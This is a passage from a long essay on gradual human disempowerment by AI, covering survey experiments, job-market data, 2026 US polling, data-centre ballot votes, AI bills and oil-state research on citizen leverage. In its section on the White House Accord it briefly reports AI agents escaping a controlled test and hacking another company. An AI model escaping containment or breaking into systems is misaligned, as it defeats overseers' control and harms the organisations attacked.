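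Yeung randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. In three of them, the governor took the same six undemocratic actions, which an earlier survey had ranked by how harmful they seemed. The mildest stopped election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the most severe was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. The actions were ordered from mild to severe in one version, from severe to mild in another, and in a mixed order in the third. In the fourth version, the governor did controversial things that weren't undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill.

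| Order of the governor's actions | Increase in likelihood of voting for removal at any given step, compared with the controversial governor |
|---|---|
| Mild to severe | 37% |
| Mixed | 43% |
| Severe to mild | 81% |

When the governor started with the worst action, 52% of people voted for removal immediately, compared with 30% when the governor started with the mildest. After two actions, the figures were about 68% and 46%. By the sixth action the gap had closed, and in each of the three versions 18% to 19% of people had never voted for removal. So escalating gradually delayed votes for removal but didn't change how many people eventually voted for it.

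This is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes the public will eventually react, but delay did the participants no harm, because the governor's early actions couldn't affect the later recall votes. The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on that assumption being false. Whether a six-month delay matters depends on what people lose in that time. Clayton describes a formal model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in which a leader takes so many small steps that citizens can no longer remove him by the time they realise what he is.

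The experiment probably also exaggerates how many people would act. Participants learned about every action and voted on it immediately, and the governor never offered an excuse. About 60% eventually voted to remove even the merely controversial governor, whereas American voters have recalled only two governors. The comparison between orders is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The actions also differed fairly little in harm, with average ratings of 50 for the mildest and 68 for the worst on a scale from 0 to 100, so a steeper escalation could have had a different effect.

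In real elections, voters have sometimes punished leaders who weakened democracy and sometimes kept them in office. Yeung notes that Polish voters re-elected President Andrzej Duda in 2020 but removed the ruling Law and Justice party at the next parliamentary election, with record turnout. Turkish voters punished the governing party in Istanbul in 2019 but didn't remove President Erdoğan when they later had the chance. The Niskanen Center's *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?* (2022) describes research by the political scientist Christopher Claassen, who finds that across many countries, public support for democracy rises when democracy declines. This thermostatic response is some of the best evidence that a public can respond to a decline that has no single dramatic moment.

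*Democracy I Like* reports a survey experiment in Germany and Poland, which found that people are more likely to defend the parts of democracy they consider important. Voters have had generations to decide that they care about elections and courts, but few have had a reason to consider whether it matters that a human understands how an agency reaches its decisions.

### Blaming the wrong cause

People who notice that they are worse off still have to work out why. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) examines how they do this, using a large national survey from the 2016 American election. Workers in jobs with a higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu accounted for the usual explanations of those views. Wu concludes that people tend to blame foreign competitors for losses that machines caused. This conclusion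 is uncertain because a factory worker may face competition from robots and imports at once.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig looked at votes in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021). They used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much automation has affected them, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now be driving a delivery van. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots arrived:

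exposure = (sum over all jobs of the chance of holding the job × how easy it is to automate) × pace of robot adoption in the country

For example, a man might have had a 60% chance of assembly work, which scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 40% chance of teaching, which scores 0.1. The part in brackets is 0.52, and it counts for more if he lives in a country that is adopting robots quickly. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and the effects of globalisation.

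These voters were reacting to gradual economic harm, and they shifted election results. But radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, so voting for one does little to slow automation. It may still be a reasonable choice for someone who wants protection from economic change in general and sees no other party offering any.

Technology also creates satisfied voters. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), by Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll, tracks British workers from 1997 to 2017. Workers with middling and high levels of education benefited from the spread of computers at work, and they became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in power. A gradual process can therefore build support for itself if more people gain than lose from it early on.

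Telling people about automation may not redirect their anger. *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) describes three survey experiments in which Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. A few paragraphs in a survey can do little to counter what people have heard from politicians for years, but the result shows that people can learn the right cause of a problem without wanting a different policy.

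All of this research concerns industrial robots, office computers and other automation from before chatbots became popular. AI is much better known than those technologies were. Many people use it, and the heads of AI companies have warned about it in public, so voters may blame it more readily than they blamed robots. They may also blame it for job losses it didn't cause. An employer who cuts staff after a bad year has a reason to blame AI, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. Such mistakes could lead to restrictions on AI earlier than the facts justify. They could also discredit AI's critics if the real cause of the losses became known.

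### What could a voter learn from the job market?

In 2026, there was respectable evidence both for and against the claim that AI was reducing employment among young people. In August, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they weren't describing a general collapse in employment.

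The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022 French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no clear fall in total employment in the exposed occupations. A Statistics Canada study, which news outlets reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do little of the work.

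These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The countries differ, and a fall in hiring can take years to show up in total employment. If a firm that used to recruit ten graduates a year now recruits six, it hasn't dismissed anyone and has nothing to announce. Four people don't have jobs they would otherwise have had, but neither the firm nor the people themselves can tell which four. Such diffuse harm is much harder to organise against than a data centre, which has a known location and neighbours.

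The Canadian result also shows why personal experience is a poor guide. Economists look for AI's effect by comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs. When hiring falls in both, something else, such as a weak economy, probably caused at least part of the fall. A family with one unemployed graduate can't make that comparison.

Suppose a woman's son can't find work in marketing, and she had previously thought there was a 30% chance that AI was a major cause of young people's trouble finding jobs. If it is a major cause, say that 60% of graduates like him would be struggling. If it isn't, 50% would be. By Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence, her estimate should rise to:

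(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 34%

She has learned almost nothing from her son's experience, because it would be common whether or not AI is a major cause. Similar stories from her neighbours would add little if the same weak economy could explain them all. Suppose she then learns that hiring has fallen only in jobs exposed to AI, which is four times as likely if AI is a major cause as if it isn't. Starting again from 30%, her estimate should rise to 63%. The statistics are far more informative than anything she sees at home, but she depends on researchers, journalists and politicians to tell her about them, and in 2026 they would have told her different things.

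The figures for workers' share of income are clearer but harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income Americans earn from producing goods and services. According to the International Business Times, 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half. The share is closer to a measure of relative disempowerment than any figure on youth hiring.

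But people don't experience their share of national income. If total income grew by 5% in a year while the workers' share fell from 50.5% to 49.6%, total pay would still rise by about 3%. The share also began falling long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large firms as well as technology. Productivity data offer little evidence that machines were already replacing workers on a large scale. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range.

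From these figures, an ordinary voter could reasonably infer that AI may be making it harder for some young people to start a career, and that workers are getting a smaller share of a growing economy, but not that the first caused the second. None of the figures measure whether people are losing influence over government. She could sensibly want the government to watch closely and still put health care or the cost of living first when choosing a candidate. If she waits five years for clearer evidence, though, she will probably compare the job market of 2031 with the one in the late 2020s, when young people were already finding it hard to get hired.

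## What has public opinion done to AI policy so far?

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few weeks later, a Republican polling firm asked voters what had decided their vote in the midterm elections of 3 November, and 1% named AI. If AI works like the issues that political scientists have studied, a demand that is popular but affects few votes should produce few national laws, but it should have more effect where people can vote on a question directly. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that prediction.

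### What Americans want

Navigator found majorities for more regulation among Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and even people who said they love AI (57%). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980 adults, also from October, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among daily AI users, 73% agreed.

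Neither question mentioned a drawback, and people tend to ask for more of anything that seems to have none. But polls that named a drawback also found large majorities for caution. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73% said it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly", and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Few people would say they were against responsibility, so that wording probably inflates the majority. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that in the same poll 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while about a third weren't sure or didn't answer.

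Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February, and YouGov (2026) reports results from May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted in late September.

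| Month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

These figures show no clear trend, and differences between the pollsters' methods could explain most of the movement. The main change in 2026 was that people cared more about AI, while which side they took changed much less. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. Navigator found that this share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The October share was about the same as for crime or taxes, but far below inflation (61%), jobs (44%) and health care (41%).

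Views of AI itself had worsened earlier. In July 2025, 48% of registered voters said AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28% said they were bad, but by December the split was 41% to 40% (Napolitan News Service, 2025). Opinion had also been evenly split in June 2023, so the enthusiasm of summer 2025 may have been brief. By March 2026, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

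In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese article on the same poll, reports that a third of Republicans shared this view of the administration.

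### Do people fear losing influence or losing work?

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can give that answer while meaning very different things by "human control", so the result isn't necessarily a mandate to prevent gradual disempowerment. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity. Others might want a caseworker to check their benefit claims, or a court to hold an AI company responsible for an accident.

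About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and polls that allow a comparison usually find more concern about jobs than about losing control of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). In the same poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. FAI's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a question that made voters choose between two worries, economic disruption and AI escaping human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

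Worry about jobs has also grown. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. That month, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults found that half feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. Democrats (61%) were more worried than Republicans (47%), according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

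Concern about children is harder to isolate, because pollsters often combine it with other concerns. When Navigator asked people to choose their top two worries about AI, 35% chose its impact on society, a category that included fake content and dependence on AI as well as students failing to develop skills. The same share chose the economy, and 44% chose safety and security, which ranged from scams to threats to humanity. Mothers were much more likely to be anxious than hopeful about AI (46% to 21%), while fathers were more likely to be hopeful than anxious (37% to 29%). But women were also more anxious than men overall, so the gap between mothers and fathers may have little to do with children.

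Two surveys come closer to asking about influence. Slashdot's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* summarizes a September 2025 Pew report in which a majority of respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll from a year later, in which 1,502 registered voters were asked who should decide the future of AI. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred the American public to billionaires in Silicon Valley. However, the poll was commissioned by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports regulating AI, and few people would choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way.

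None of these questions captures a gradual loss of influence very well. Pollsters might do better to ask whether people would accept a benefits decision in a day instead of six weeks if no official could explain or overrule it. Many would probably say yes, particularly if they had already experienced the longer wait. Until pollsters ask about trade-offs like this, support for "human control" is weak evidence that people would give up a convenient service to keep it.

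Still, there are signs that some people have noticed something like relative disempowerment. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the impression of Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026. He said the voters he heard from felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done. This is only one adviser's account, and people said similar things about globalisation, but it is closer to relative disempowerment than anything in the polls.

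Americans are more worried about AI than most. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all the countries. Trust in government varied even more, with 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks trusting their own country to regulate AI well. Trust like India's could give a government room to act early, but it could also mean that few people check whether it does. American opinion is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure other governments will face, and companies may meet less resistance in countries like South Korea than in the United States.

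### Forty wins out of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local contests about data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). About half of the contests were in Ohio.

| Result | Contests |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
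| Voters approved a partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters approved another binding limit, such as a public vote on large projects | 5 |
| Voters rejected rezoning or another step that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Voters opposed data centres on a non-binding question | 9 |
| Voters rejected a review requirement for new developments | 1 |

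The nine non-binding votes are no more of a constraint than a poll. The other 31 wins had legal effect and are the clearest case so far of the public directly stopping or slowing part of AI's expansion.

Towns that welcome data centres are less likely to vote on them, because a question usually reaches a local ballot when residents have collected signatures or officials expect a dispute. The local results therefore don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. However, statewide polling also suggests that opposition is common. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

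At the same election, AI came last among the things that drove people's choice of candidate, at 1%. That figure is from Cygnal, a Republican firm whose founder, Brent Buchanan, described it in a webinar that Mills reports. Navigator found that 21% considered AI a top-five priority, but it asked a different question. Someone can put AI fifth on a list and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Gold also reports that in September AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

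In a local ballot question, an issue doesn't have to compete with other issues for a person's vote. A woman who dislikes both data centres and the Democratic candidate for governor can vote against both. The question also has a yes-or-no answer, so she doesn't need to know what a "frontier model" is or which party has the better plan for one.

A data centre is also easier to oppose because it is visible and in a known place. Neighbours can see the site, hear the cooling fans and read the planning application, so they know whom to blame and have time to object before construction begins. Their council or county decides how land may be used, so a few thousand votes can settle the matter. A resident who objects to software in a national benefits agency has none of these advantages.

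Local decisions also favour opponents because residents live with the noise and construction traffic, while most users of the computing power live elsewhere. Residents who reject a data centre keep their access to ChatGPT. In a national vote to limit AI, people would have to weigh the services they use against the harms they fear, and the majority for limits would probably be much smaller.

### Did data centres affect who won office?

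Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres a main issue in his campaign for the US Senate in Ohio and called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won, but Democrats were gaining seats across the country, including a net 262 in state legislatures by 5 November, so he might have won without mentioning data centres.

According to Mamo, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Shapiro was re-elected and Abbott lost, but these results are weak evidence of whether the shift won votes. The shift does suggest that both men thought opposing voters was risky, though Mamo hadn't seen their private polling. Politicians can respond to an issue that decides few votes if they fear it will decide more, just as senators moved towards gun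 owners before elections.

Politicians have a further reason to pay attention. When Cygnal asked survey respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So although AI had not determined their vote, many would welcome a politician who took on the AI industry.

### Is the opposition really about AI?

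The simplest explanation for the local votes is that people dislike living near large industrial buildings. Voters who oppose data centres cite their noise and their use of water, electricity and land. Some of the measures closely match these complaints. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves a say over any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day. The same thresholds would apply to a factory.

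If that were the whole explanation, companies could overcome much of the opposition by paying for their own power plants, using less water and building further from houses, without changing human influence over AI.

Some evidence points to a wider unease. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. When moderators explained that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those services already worked well enough. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same webinar that broader anxiety about AI affects how people see the data centres, but he warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.

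Distrust of technology companies may connect opinion about data centres with opinion about AI. In the survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin present, 71% of Americans said they didn't trust big technology companies at all to do what was best for society when developing data centres. Opinion about data centres also closely tracked opinion about AI. Among Democrats, 88% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres and 86% said so about AI, and among Republicans the figures were 69% and 68%. But people often give the same answer to two similar questions asked one after the other, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

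Most likely, the local harms from a data centre are enough to start a campaign against it, and distrust of AI and its makers makes the campaign easier to win. Researchers could test this by describing the same building, with the same noise and water use, to three randomly chosen groups of residents, calling it an AI data centre for one group, a data centre for hospital records for another and a car-parts factory for the third. If the AI version were much less popular, unease about AI would be adding substantially to the opposition. Researchers could also offer residents free electricity and see how many changed their minds.

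Even if the opposition is partly about AI, blocking data centres is an indirect way to constrain it. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can apply in the next county, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres. The bans would slow AI noticeably only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites. They would then slow AI used for medical research as much as AI used to replace caseworkers.

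### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

It is harder to tell whether public opinion caused other policies, because legislators rarely admit to following polls or to ignoring them. A law probably had another cause if it passed before the public took an interest, or if its main provisions differ from what people said they wanted. If an accident or scandal came just before a law, it may explain both the law and the polls.

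States passed laws on the most powerful AI models before many Americans considered AI a top priority. California passed one in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, when only 7% of Americans called AI a top-five priority. Legislators, above all Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, had worked on these bills with safety advocates and negotiated over them with the industry. Public support probably made the laws safer to vote for, but the initiative of these legislators and advocates explains their passage better than public pressure does.

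AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried to get Congress to override state AI laws, a step known as federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed a milder version. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that their draft would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks and stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

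Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October many Democrats considered the draft unacceptable because it pre-empted stronger state laws. By December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer did, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

The public probably deserves only part of the credit. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry itself (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI, which isn't a strong demand for states' rights. State officials in both parties had their own reasons to keep their powers, and Democratic leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Public hostility to the industry made a vote for pre-emption awkward to defend. The obstacles to passing a bill in Congress explain much of the rest, because this time the companies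 needed a new law.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 29 September he nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The companies promised to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but 商傳媒 notes that the commitments are voluntary, with no specified consequences for breaking them.

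In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. How much these measures constrain the companies will depend largely on what the standards require and whether the auditors can publish unfavorable findings.

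A security incident and warnings from industry figures are the most likely causes of the Accord. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for a slowdown. According to Lange, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of that call. With an election five weeks away, public concern gave the White House a reason to show it was acting, and the companies may have preferred a voluntary deal to a law.

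If the Accord was partly meant to reassure voters, it had little immediate success. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the day after the signing, 57% of voters said the administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough. In November, 56% of voters still disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved. People might not have heard of the Accord, or might not have believed in it. Either explanation eases the worry that a symbolic measure will quickly satisfy the public.

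### Three bills in Congress

Congress passed no bills regulating AI companies in 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In December three more ambitious proposals were on the table. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Beyond that they differ:

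- Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** also uses independent checkers, but a company would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development.

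None of them is law, and their chances are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will still need some Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

Public opinion is a more plausible cause here than it was for the state laws. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked new Democratic bills to pressure from voters worried about their communities. Hashim and colleagues say that vague calls for action became concrete bills within a few months, and the share of Americans who called AI a top priority roughly doubled in the same period.

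But the incidents and the companies' warnings also came in those months, and may have influenced both legislators and voters. Specialists also seem to have shaped the bills, because the public's most common fear is about jobs, while the three bills mainly address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Senator Ruben Gallego's plan for a public jobs programme is closer to what people say worries them, but Hashim and Irwin list it as one idea among many. Most likely, public concern gave legislators more to gain from having an AI bill, while experts and advocates largely decided what went into it. In the European evidence on salience, too, attention made governments more likely to act but didn't clearly bring their actions closer to what the majority wanted.

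### What did the industry's money buy?

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it started in August 2025. It has campaigned for a single national framework to replace separate state rules, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides therefore relied on money from the AI industry.

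Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for an open US House seat in New York City. His defeat was useful to the industry because other legislators may now hesitate to sponsor similar laws. But the primary was crowded, and one defeat can't show that the group's spending caused it. Bores has since founded the organisation that commissioned the September poll.

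If the aim was a weak national law that overrode state laws, the spending had not achieved it by December. The leading bills had become stricter since June and no longer overrode state laws. The spending could still have influenced which bills reached a vote, or discouraged legislators from proposing something stronger, and neither effect would show up in election results. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, said at the webinar that some industry leaders want rules that don't do very much and will work with both parties to get them. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to be far higher than in the midterms.

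### Which measures would slow a gradual loss of influence?

The Accord covers only the safety practices of the companies that build the most advanced AI. An auditor could find no fault with any of those practices while the benefits agency remained unable to overrule its own software.

The main bills have the same gap. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan focused on developers and did not directly cover most businesses and agencies that use AI. That focus suits the danger of a rogue model or a cyberattack, but gradual disempowerment depends at least as much on what employers, ministries and courts do with models that work as intended.

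Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing a gradual loss of human influence. Its limit on how fast AI capabilities grow would slow the replacement of human work and give people longer to notice and respond. Its human oversight requirement could keep AI companies from handing their own research entirely to machines, which would preserve human influence at one important point, but it would not require anyone to keep a human caseworker. Data-centre bans could also give people more time, but only if they spread widely. A jobs programme like Gallego's would protect incomes and perhaps some of the standing that comes with work, though people would depend on the government to keep funding it.

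Laws on how organisations use AI bear on the problem more directly, and work on them began before most voters were paying attention. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits. Colorado passed a law in 2024 under which people who lost a job, a loan or a government service through an AI system's decision could appeal, with human review where technically possible. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

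## Would voters keep their leverage as AI replaces human work?

Businesses can win delays like the one in Colorado partly because a state needs their investment and the jobs they provide. Citizens have similar leverage because the state needs their taxes, work, military service and everyday cooperation. If AI took over most human work, people could keep the right to vote but lose much of what makes a government afraid to ignore them. This is hard to test because no state has ever stopped needing most of its people. The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, and it offers some hope for existing democracies.

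### Why states need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues borrow part of their argument from the historian Charles Tilly, who held that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies paid for schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think similar pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

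States also depend on cooperation. Most people pay taxes and obey rules without anyone forcing them, and officials and police officers can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, so it can't treat the families and towns they come from too badly.

Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 from people's wages and spending, and $20 from company profits. If a tenth of the population stopped paying, the government would lose $8. If AI reversed those shares, so that only $20 came from wages and spending, the same tax strike would cost it $2. If the government then paid everyone a monthly income, it would also gain leverage over them, because it could threaten to stop paying.

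### Which kinds of leverage would go first?

Nobody has measured how quickly citizens would lose each kind of leverage, so any prediction about the order in which they would lose them depends on a guess about which jobs are hardest to automate.

Strikes by office workers would probably lose their force first, perhaps within a few years in some offices. A benefits agency whose software handles most claims can wait out a walkout by its clerks. Strikes by nurses, electricians and lorry drivers would stay disruptive for longer, because automating their work takes robots as well as software. These workers might even gain some power for a while if a booming economy ran short of people to do physical work.

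When AI replaces officials, the public loses the benefit of their judgment. A caseworker, for example, can bend a cruel rule or tell a reporter about it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some governments would welcome replacing such officials, because AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

The government's reliance on taxing workers would probably take longer to fade. Income and payroll taxes provide roughly four-fifths of US federal revenue, and employees' pay and benefits still make up about half of gross domestic income. If that share fell by one percentage point a year, much faster than its long-run decline, it would take about 25 years to halve. A sudden wave of automation could shorten this considerably.

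Governments will probably need human soldiers and police for a long time too, since an automated army requires a lot of new hardware. But surveillance doesn't, so a government with software that identifies protest organisers early could make protesting much more dangerous well before it could do without police officers.

Unlike the other kinds of leverage, a vote doesn't depend on how useful the voter is. Someone who produces nothing has one vote, the same as a surgeon. If the other kinds weaken, the public's influence will depend largely on whether votes alone can control a government.

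### What happened when oil replaced taxes

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from sources such as oil exports instead of from taxing its people. If governments listen to citizens because they need their taxes, these countries should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its fuel exports five years earlier, as a percentage of its economy. Simplified, his model was:

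democracy now = a + b × fuel exports five years ago + other factors

The other factors included income, religion and how democratic the country had been five years before. Ross estimated b at −0.035, so a country with fuel exports worth 45% of its economy, such as Nigeria or Kuwait, would score about one and a half points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other farm products had no such negative effect. This difference fits the idea that citizens lose influence when a government can get rich without them, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and less of the money goes to the state.

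The evidence for the tax explanation is weaker. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Taxes also had no clear effect on democracy after two or three years. Accounting for government spending, which can buy off discontent, reduced the estimated effect of oil by 7%, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6%.

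Oil countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history. Researchers can account for these differences by comparing each country with itself over time. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he made that comparison.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on comparisons of this kind, using data from as far back as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many estimates suggested that they became more democratic. Haber and Menaldo also graphed 53 resource-dependent countries one by one and found only eight where resources might have harmed democracy.

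*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

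| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, countries with little or no oil | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo for mostly comparing oil countries with their own past. Many countries without oil were becoming democratic in the same years. If an oil country became slightly freer while similar countries without oil became much freer, oil might still have slowed its move toward democracy.

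This is a good reply, but it leaves some doubt. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that government control of the profits caused the change. They also estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil producers. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect. Oil money has probably helped some dictatorships survive since about 1980, but it is far from the main thing that determines how democratic a country is.

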